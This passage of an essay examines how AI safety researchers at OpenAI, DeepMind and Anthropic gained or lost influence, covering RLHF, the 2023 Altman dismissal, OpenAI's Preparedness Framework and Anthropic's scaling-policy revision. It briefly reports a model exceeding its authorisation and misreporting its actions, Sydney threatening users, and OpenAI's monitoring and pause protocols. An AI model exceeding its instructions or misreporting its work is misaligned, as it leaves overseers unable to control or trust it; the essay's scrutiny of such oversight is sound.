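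Ngo adds that safety arguments helped justify making the models bigger. Dario Amodei, who ran OpenAI's safety team and later left with colleagues to found Anthropic, pushed to scale up from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3. He argued in part that researchers needed a model strong enough to discuss human values with. Ngo believes that Christiano opposed the scaling inside the company and Irving supported it.

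### DeepMind's safety team and its language models

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave talks about the dangers of advanced AI before the company existed. He set up its technical safety team and, at about the same time, a secretive group to build general AI. Some of Ngo's friends called the second group the "danger team". Ngo recalls that both groups had trouble recruiting because few people at DeepMind took general AI that seriously. He also recalls that by 2018 another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, held almost all the executive power.

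DeepMind's leaders paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. They expected progress to come from agents acting in virtual worlds, and Hassabis thought that language without experience of the world was of limited use. Irving helped change their minds. He knew that OpenAI was developing much larger models, though he couldn't say so, and he argued that human language already contains what people have learned from the world. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained with RLHF and described in September 2022.

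Sparrow was real safety research. The team wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not pretending to be human, and paid people to try to make the model break them, which they managed 8% of the time. But DeepMind also learned from Sparrow how to make a chatbot, and Ngo considers it important for Gemini, the company's later line of products. Hassabis had expected the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to fail, but concluded afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

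Irving, a safety researcher, carried both the technique and a sense of urgency from OpenAI to its main rival, DeepMind. His move seems to work against the aim of keeping alignment ahead of capabilities, but it is less clear that it was corporativism. He had already favoured larger language models while at OpenAI, so he did not give up an objection to building them in exchange for a position at DeepMind.

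DeepMind provides one clear case of a demand about who controls the technology. After Google bought the company in 2014, its founders spent years seeking a legal structure that would give them more independence, but they were defeated when Google ended the talks in 2021. Too little is public about what the safety team itself asked for, before or after 2021, to say whether its demands narrowed.

### Did alignment research become capabilities research?

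Ngo thinks that "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning. He believes a far-sighted person trying only to build better AI would have done very little differently in the papers that took RLHF from toy problems to InstructGPT. He isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he thinks people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend, a pattern he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with power.

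Christiano still defends the work. He argues that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone has implemented the basic solutions, and that building a system teaches you more about how it fails than speculation does. Debate and amplification also need the same technical ingredients as RLHF. He thinks RLHF had little commercial impact at the time and that someone would have developed it soon anyway. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

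Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was not convinced. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had brought around $10 billion of extra investment into AI capabilities, and he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that people were impressed because ChatGPT was easy to use and because they hadn't noticed how good the underlying models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

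The evidence on that point is messy. Habryka and Ngo both cite Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that insulted and threatened users in early 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but Habryka relied on another writer's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Ngo also cites the InstructGPT comparison and adds that the larger model had undergone supervised fine-tuning. But the paper's headline result compared InstructGPT with the original GPT-3, which had neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF, so it can't separate their effects. The cleanest test would compare two models that OpenAI sold in 2022, one trained with full RLHF and the other with a simpler method based on highly rated answers. Christiano thought the gap between them was real but modest, and commenters pointed out that the two might also have learned from different data.

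The two sides disagreed less about the size of the effect than their tone suggests. Christiano said he could accept $10 billion if total investment was $200–500 billion, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought this money was several times more dangerous than average because so much of it would go directly into building general AI.

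Christiano's weakest argument is that others would have done the same work. The obvious candidates were DeepMind, where Irving led the effort, and Anthropic, which people from OpenAI had founded. Ngo makes this point too, and calls the result a colossal failure of coordination. If a few dozen people who knew one another were each racing because the others would, they could at least have tried to agree not to. This failure is closer to spontaneism than to corporativism, although their disagreement about whether the work was harmful counts against spontaneism.

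Christiano's claim that safety researchers made up a small part of the field is better supported. Google researchers with no particular interest in alignment invented the transformer, the design all these models use, and Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text was also unrelated to alignment.

It is fairer to judge RLHF by whether it led to the work that was supposed to follow. Ngo says that, roughly speaking, it never did, which is a little too harsh. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to supervise GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising something smarter than themselves. GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, well above its supervisor but below its own best. However, RLHF became a standard part of every major chatbot within about two years, while the work meant to follow it is still mostly research.

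Corporativism depends on what the researchers stopped demanding, so side effects like these can't establish it. Ngo offers more personal evidence. He could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's time there. He also discovered that he had once voted down a post criticising the field's attitude to AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He admits that prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI, and describes "flinching away" from the thought that its chief executive, Sam Altman, might not mean what he said. This is good testimony about one person, though Ngo is looking back after changing his mind. It also fits the popular version of corporativism better than Boggs's, because it is about motives.

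### OpenAI's safety teams and the people who left

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to building AGI first. No developer had made a stronger promise about its direction. The charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years. But OpenAI decides when that condition is met, and its safety staff have no power to invoke the promise.

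They had more success in asking for resources. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, which would have been a shrinking share of the total as OpenAI bought more. People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never got close to 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

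Like the German councils that bargained over wages, a team that bargains over computing power has accepted that the company will go on building. But Leike was still contesting OpenAI's direction when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. By the test for corporativism, this was a defeat, because management took away the researchers' say while they were still trying to use it.

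The reasons people gave for leaving vary a good deal:

- Christiano left in early 2021 to go back to theoretical work.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached general AI.
- Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe, and soon started a company of his own.
- Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and said that OpenAI had supported such work.
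- Miles Brundage, who advised on the company's readiness for general AI, left that October to publish more freely. He thought that neither OpenAI nor any other developer was ready.

Some researchers clearly left in protest, but not all did. Their silence before leaving is weak evidence of their reasons. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and estimated that the shares he risked made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after reporters exposed it.

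In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. That September, more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading developers backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have legally required safety testing. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. The employees' support for binding outside rules is hard to reconcile with corporativism.

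The departures probably left a safety staff that objects less, even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind. OpenAI created a smaller Mission Alignment team in September 2024, mainly to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. It disbanded that team in February 2026 and moved its few members to other work. There is no sign that the team ever had a say over what OpenAI built.

### The board's removal of Sam Altman

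On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Four of the six directors, including Sutskever, voted to remove him. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors lost their seats.

The board's dismissal of Altman was not Jacobinism, because the staff had never had the power to choose the chief executive, so the board took no power from them. It resembled Jacobinism in that a small central body acted in the name of humanity, which the nonprofit existed to serve, and against the wishes of nearly everyone who worked there. Altman's return was not a Jacobin takeover of the board either, because the board was not an elected assembly. Existing directors chose new ones, and Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant had come with a seat.

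The board lost because it had little power beyond its legal authority. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to resign, and Microsoft, which had invested some $13 billion and supplied the computers, offered all of them jobs. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. The directors barely explained their decision, so employees who might have sympathised had no reasons to weigh against these incentives. Sutskever signed the staff letter and said he regretted his part in the board's actions.

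It isn't clear that the board fired Altman over safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board blamed a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety had not led to the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which is compatible with the firm's findings.

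The episode showed that OpenAI's employees could coordinate very quickly and force a change in who ran the company, which they did to restore their chief executive. As far as outsiders know, they never threatened to leave over how much computing power the Superalignment team received.

The nonprofit's control came into question again in December 2024, when OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Twelve former employees, several of whom had worked on safety, filed a court brief opposing the change. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The final arrangement, in October 2025, gave the nonprofit about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, and it removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit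 also kept a safety committee that can stop the release of a model. The critics won part of what they wanted, but they had already left the company, and the officials who obtained the concession had legal powers that no employee has.

### What safety staff can stop

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for dangerous models. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends whether to release a model. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Company leaders appoint the group's members for one year at a time.

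The group has the final say on descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm and, in doubtful cases, on whether the framework covers a model. But leaders can accept whatever risk remains, and they can change the framework itself with only advice from the group. Under the framework, the board can reverse the leaders' decisions and its safety committee can review them, but both consist of directors, not safety staff.

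The 2025 version also loosened a commitment. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The policy's text is a little stricter. OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, though it would make all these judgements itself.

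The best evidence that safety staff have influence comes from 2026. In August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that the models were aligned. It had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and had found that its Astra model might be "critical" at hacking, a level at which its framework requires it to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had delayed its research at great cost, and that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. When the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety,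 security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. This is the closest thing to a veto that OpenAI's safety staff are known to have, and it applies to only one run at a time.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorisation and one of how it reported its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After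 It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI dropped a flagship product weeks before its launch because of alignment tests, despite fierce competition. This is strong evidence against the view that its safety staff have no real influence. OpenAI did this even though the framework doesn't track deception as a separate danger, although OpenAI does consider it when judging whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough.

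It is weaker evidence that they could win a real dispute with management. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons for the delay. The company was also under outside pressure. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. In September, after resignations and public warnings from former researchers, Altman told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) notes that the company was then so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The tests delayed the product line by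 weeks but did not change its direction, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI's safety staff have roughly what Boggs called co-management. They have a say in how, and sometimes when, the company builds and releases models, but not in whether it builds them. They are in a weaker position than the German works councils in one respect, because employees elected the councils and the law protected them, while OpenAI's leaders choose the Safety Advisory Group and can rewrite its rules.

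Many of the researchers have not stopped contesting the company's direction. Leike and Kokotajlo kept objecting and then left, which Boggs's account of Germany does not really allow for, since his skilled workers stayed in their factories. Boggs's description fits the job better than the people who have held it, though it may come to fit the people too if those who object keep leaving. OpenAI now says it favours international standards on when developers ought to slow down or halt, even at the cost of slower progress in what its models can do. This is the company's own position on its direction, and its safety staff have no means of enforcing it.

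## Anthropic, a developer founded by safety researchers

At the start of 2021, seven people, several of whom had worked on safety research, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These researchers became employers themselves, whereas the skilled workers Boggs describes always had an employer to bargain with. The closest parallel in Boggs's essay is the Italian factory occupations of 1920, which ended with the workers giving the factories back.

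Anthropic's founders started their own company and did not need to win influence in someone else's, so the usual test for corporativism does not fit them well. An easier test is whether they kept to the aims they announced at the start.

### What the founders said they would do

Anthropic (2021) called itself "an AI safety and research company" when it announced its first $124 million of investment in May 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said it wanted to make the research advances needed to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them in a way that benefits people. He expected the company to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Anthropic therefore planned from the beginning to build stronger models and eventually products, so making them was not in itself drift.

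The founders explained their thinking at more length in the Future of Life Institute's interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, described capabilities as a central pillar with safety research wrapped around it like a helix. The founders thought they needed large models because some behaviour appears only at scale. Dario's example was adding three-digit numbers. A model with five billion parameters always got the sums wrong, while one with a hundred billion got 70 or 80% right. If dangerous abilities can appear as abruptly, researchers who have only small models will not foresee them.

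He also compared a large model to a computing cluster or an office. He considered it close to neutral infrastructure and thought the work people did with it was what mattered. This is the most questionable part of the founders' case, because a better model also attracts customers and spurs competitors, whatever its makers use it for.

Asked about the race between developers, he called it a balance. He said Anthropic "shouldn't be racing ahead" by building models much bigger than other organisations' or stirring up excitement about the latest advances, but should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

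Some people understood Anthropic to be making a firmer promise in private. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in the first round, got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Employees later said this described the company's priorities at the time and was never a commitment. Without a written record, outsiders can't tell whether Amodei broke a promise or Moskovitz misunderstood him.

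At first Anthropic behaved as its founders had said it would. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released Claude to the public only after ChatGPT had appeared. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as better than its rivals' best models.

### The company in late 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos models are now among the most capable in the world. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of defenders so that they could fix the flaws first. The release was cautious, but Anthropic had such a model to restrict only because it was working at the frontier.

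The company listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) described it as the biggest stock market debut ever, at $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The listing and a private sale of shares together raised about $119.5 billion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026), nearly a thousand times as much as the first funding round. Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

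Anthropic limits its shareholders' power in unusual ways. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Outside investors therefore can't vote the founders out for being too careful.

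Investors can still decline to buy more shares. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reported that the company expects to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) found "wiggle room" in how the listing documents describe the public-benefit promise. The arrangement allows the founders to be cautious but does not require them to be.

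Amodei's standard in 2022 was "reasonably close to state of the art." Anthropic's own models are now the state of the art, so the company has changed by that standard.

### The scaling policy of 2023 and its revision

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP), a developer's own rules tying further development or release to safety measures. Anthropic (2023) modelled it loosely on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) set the safeguards required for a given degree of dangerous capability. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It designed the tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, while there was still time to stop.

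The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed much of this.

| | September 2023 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it clearly leads the field, or if all competitors at that level have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
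| Paying for a pause | Anthropic will manage its finances so that it can afford one | No equivalent |
| Rivals' models | The danger from other companies' models does not excuse danger from Anthropic's | Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger from others, if its board and the trust approve |
| Thresholds | Safety levels with lists of required controls, each defined before Anthropic trains models at the level below | Four capability thresholds, with one set of safeguards that Anthropic plans for itself and a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry |
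| Outside review | A guess that a later level would need external audits | At least one outside reviewer if a report on a "highly capable" model is heavily redacted, and a yearly outside check on procedure |

The pause commitment had been the centre of the policy. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was "perhaps the most notable aspect". In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the whole policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

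The 2023 version of the commitment already allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research group, point out that the second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. With several companies close together at the frontier, Anthropic could probably have invoked the wider exception fairly soon.

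Even so, the 2026 version is a large retreat. Anthropic would still delay in two situations, but to recognize them it must know what competitors have built and how well they protect it, and it admits that it will often lack that information. If it delays while ahead, it can resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither commitment applies in a close race against careless competitors, the case that worries people most.

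Anthropic also changed the thresholds. Under the previous version, it would have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Now the first threshold for automated research is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic recommends that the industry respond to such a model with a strong safety case and security good enough to keep most state-backed hackers from stealing it. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons.

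The new policy strengthened outside review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff, and they may publish criticism of the company as long as they protect confidential information. However, Anthropic's officers, board and trust decide whether a report is redacted heavily enough to require a review. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether to go ahead, and the reviewers cannot stop them.

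Overall, the changes weaken Anthropic's promises about what it will build but strengthen those about what it will disclose. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers its most dangerous internal models as well as public ones. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

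### Karnofsky's reasons and the critics' replies

Holden Karnofsky led the revision. He had helped METR, the evaluator, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and he joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei.

Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals. He had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and help people agree about the risks. He thinks Anthropic's policy did push the company to work harder. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to stop users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical or biological weapons, and he doubts they would have done so without the policy.

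Karnofsky's main complaint was about the higher safety levels. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years they would have models needing protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much. Employees who judged that a model needed it would therefore have been calling for a halt that their leaders thought unwise. He believed this distorted the company's assessment of risk.

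He had also come to doubt that there would be a clear point at which to pause. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping people make weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused on evidence like this would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He added that a proposal to call the race a draw is most credible when it comes from whoever is winning.

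Many replies to Karnofsky's post were angry. One commenter said that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples, though he wished the original policy had not so strongly suggested a unilateral promise.

He may well be right about his own hopes in 2023, since METR's first post on these policies did suggest an escape clause. But Anthropic described something firmer to the British government, and it was reasonable for readers to believe it.

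Another commenter objected to his dividing developers into cautious and incautious ones, arguing that caution describes how a company behaves, so a developer that speeds up to match a reckless rival has become less cautious, whatever its intentions. This seems only partly right to me, because a company could match its rivals' speed and still spend more on safeguards.

 It does show how much depends on Anthropic actually doing so.

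Other critics focused on politics. One pointed out that the European Union's code of practice already requires developers to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, so some of the regulation Karnofsky thought distant had arrived. However, companies largely use their own methods to decide what is acceptable. Several critics asked why Anthropic treated public support for slowing down as fixed when its leaders could try to change it. Williams and Freund similarly argue that if the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should press harder for rules that bind everyone.

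Anthropic and Karnofsky also emphasised different reasons for the change. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Karnofsky wrote that the change was mainly about fixing design flaws. Both can be true, but a design flaw would have justified a revision even without competitors, while competition would have pressured Anthropic to drop even a well-designed pause.

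Outside opinion was divided. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said he had never believed in the policy, and a LessWrong reader of the same article asked where Yudkowsky had said so in advance. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to prefer an honest admission to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They still think the revision makes the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely.

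Some signs suggest that Anthropic revised its policy in good faith. It explained the change before it reached the levels that might have forced a pause, it lost some people's trust, and outsiders accepted part of its reasoning. But it could already see those levels approaching when it made the change, which spared it an enormous loss. The evidence fits a sincere change of mind and a convenient one about equally well.

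### How much of the field works at Anthropic

In April 2026, someone who had worked on METR's original proposal for scaling policies claimed that in 2024 Anthropic already employed more of the AI safety field's "skill-weighted" talent than any other organisation, and that by 2026 it employed a clear majority. The writer concluded that without Anthropic there is hardly a separate AI safety community to speak of.

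This is a well-placed insider's judgement, made without giving a headcount or a method for weighting skill. Suppose there were 1,000 safety researchers and Anthropic employed 200 of them. It would have most of the skill-weighted talent only if its researchers counted, on average, for more than four times as much as the others. Someone who rates people by their ability to work on the largest models will tend to find the most talent at companies that have such models.

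Commenters called the conclusion an exaggeration and pointed to the many safety organisations outside Anthropic. One suggested that the claim might mean only that groups without close ties to a leading developer have little influence, and thought this plausible for technical work but false for policy, forecasting and public opinion. Another said technical researchers might feel dependent because many of the most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models and the big developers publish late or not at all. An outsider may therefore spend months rediscovering something a company already knows.

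The narrower claim, that technical safety research increasingly depends on Anthropic, is easier to believe. If true, it would also matter for the field's independence, because people who hope to work at a company, need access to its models or receive donations from its employees have reasons to soften their criticism of it, even if nobody asks them to.

### The case for calling it Jacobinism

Anthropic justified its 2026 policy by arguing that if responsible developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The Bolsheviks reasoned similarly when they spoke of a beleaguered fortress. In both arguments, the cause is in danger and worse people are waiting to take over, so the group that represents the cause must keep its position and put off the restraints it would normally accept.

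The argument also implies that if the future depends on a careful company staying in front, other people who care about safety should join it, fund it or at least avoid damaging it. The April post described a "make Anthropic win" plan, in which Anthropic would take the lead and use its advantage to invest in safer but less competitive methods. But nobody has defined when Anthropic would have won. Each new Claude model gives competitors a reason to hurry, which in turn gives Anthropic a reason not to slow down.

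Richard Ngo, the former OpenAI researcher, described a broader version of this problem before the policy changed. In a 2024 post, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, he argued that the AI safety community is structurally power-seeking. By this he meant that it tends to act in ways that increase its own power, for example by raising money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favouring job candidates who share its concerns. He did not accuse its members of selfishness, and he accepted that good causes often need some power. But outsiders can't easily tell a group that wants power for everyone's benefit from one that simply wants power. He also thought that these strategies provoke opposition, because societies have strong defences against groups that try to accumulate power.

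Ngo recommended work that people would see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing power from becoming too concentrated. He also thought it mattered more that decision-makers were competent than that they were already worried about AI. Anthropic's history since then supports his warning about opposition. Some members of the Trump administration have called AI safety a scheme by Anthropic to capture its regulators. They are wrong about the motive, but that does not help much, because Ngo's point was that outsiders would find the motive hard to judge.

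The best reply to the Jacobin reading is that Anthropic has not taken over anything that belonged to the AI safety community. Unlike the Russian workers, the community had no elected assemblies to lose. It never voted on whether to build frontier models, and Anthropic has no power to expel anyone from it. Researchers joined Anthropic by choice, and those who think the company should stop say so openly on LessWrong, in the comments on a post by one of its senior employees.

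The case therefore does not meet the test for Jacobinism. It resembles Jacobinism in its justification, and the resemblance would become more serious if the groups outside Anthropic grew too weak or too dependent to object. That could happen through hiring alone, without anyone suppressing them.

### The Pentagon's terms and the $40 million

Two of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 bear on whether its founders still hold their original aims. In February the US Defense Department insisted that it be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

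The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept serious losses on principle. It put government business at risk and antagonized an administration that could hurt the company in other ways. The refusal is weaker evidence about the founders' original aims, because the dispute concerned how a customer could use Claude. Anthropic could win it completely and still build more powerful models as fast as before. Officials also objected that a private supplier should not set limits on the armed forces beyond those in law. Someone who shares Anthropic's view of surveillance may still be uneasy that such a decision depended so much on one company's leaders.

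The other decision was to give a second $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) made this donation in July, after a first $20 million in February, and said the group could not use either donation to influence the election of any candidate. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that requiring companies to be transparent was no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine companies that behave unsafely, and ultimately slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Amodei published an essay in 2026 alongside a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, and promised substantial financial backing for the proposal.

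Governments could use these powers against Anthropic, so the spending is hard to dismiss as ordinary lobbying. But it is also a bid for influence of the kind Ngo described. A company that helps write the rules can shape them around practices it already follows, so that complying costs it less than it costs competitors. Anthropic's announcement also called for tighter controls on exporting advanced chips, which it defends on security grounds but which would also hold back Chinese rivals. The spending therefore doesn't establish what the founders want. Their response to a rule that would delay one of their own models would be much better evidence.

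### The case for calling it corporativism

Anthropic's scaling policy is an unusually clear written record of the narrowing of demands that marks corporativism. In 2023 it included a rule about whether the company could continue training its models. By 2026 most of its firm commitments were about reports, reviews and who can read them.

The label is an odd fit for the founders, since they control the company and can change its purpose without anyone's permission. The label applies to them only if the relevant institution is the AI industry as a whole. They have won a leading place in that industry, and they now treat its pace as something competitors set and they can't change alone.

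The strongest evidence against this reading is that Anthropic still contests the industry's direction in public. Its support for binding outside rules has grown. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a safety-testing bill, by removing most pre-harm enforcement, and then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. By 2026 it was asking for governments to have the power to block a model's deployment in advance, though it was also promising less restraint of its own. The power it wants would cover only deployment, while its 2023 promise also covered training.

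Anthropic's ordinary safety researchers are closer to the workers Boggs described. Under the 2026 policy, staff with regular clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports and report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. This is better co-management than most employees have, but others decide whether to train or release a model. Karnofsky says people inside the company debated whether the new roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, so some of them were evidently still arguing about direction. Too little of that debate is public to show whether they later stopped.

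A closer parallel to the founders is the socialist parties of southern Europe, which disappointed Boggs once they were in government. Anthropic's founders likewise took charge of an institution to use it for their cause, found that competition left them less freedom than they had hoped, and drew in many of the movement's most skilled people. But unlike the voters who could remove those governments, the AI safety community has no vote at Anthropic, where seven founders and a board mostly elected by the trust hold power.

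## The funders of AI safety research and the evaluators they support

Nobody elects the funders of AI safety research either. For years one wealthy couple supplied much of the money, and their advisers decided which groups could afford to hire. In principle, a funder could decide from above what the community works on, as the central party did in Boggs's account. Funding could also lead to something like co-management if the organisations that test AI companies came to depend on those companies for money and therefore asked less of them.

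### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy grew out of a foundation that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched in 2011 to give away his Facebook fortune. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to identify which causes do the most good per dollar. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*), only a small part of it to AI safety.

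According to the 2026 genealogy of the field, Open Philanthropy spent $1.2 million on technical safety research in 2015, $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Its spending peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and was about $28 million in 2024. These totals exclude policy work, such as the $55 million over five years that founded a research centre at Georgetown University in 2019, so the fall after 2021 doesn't show that Open Philanthropy lost interest in AI.

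Most of the jump in 2017 came from a single grant. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years for general support, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. The announcement said that the main benefit would come from the partnership, not the funding. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy.

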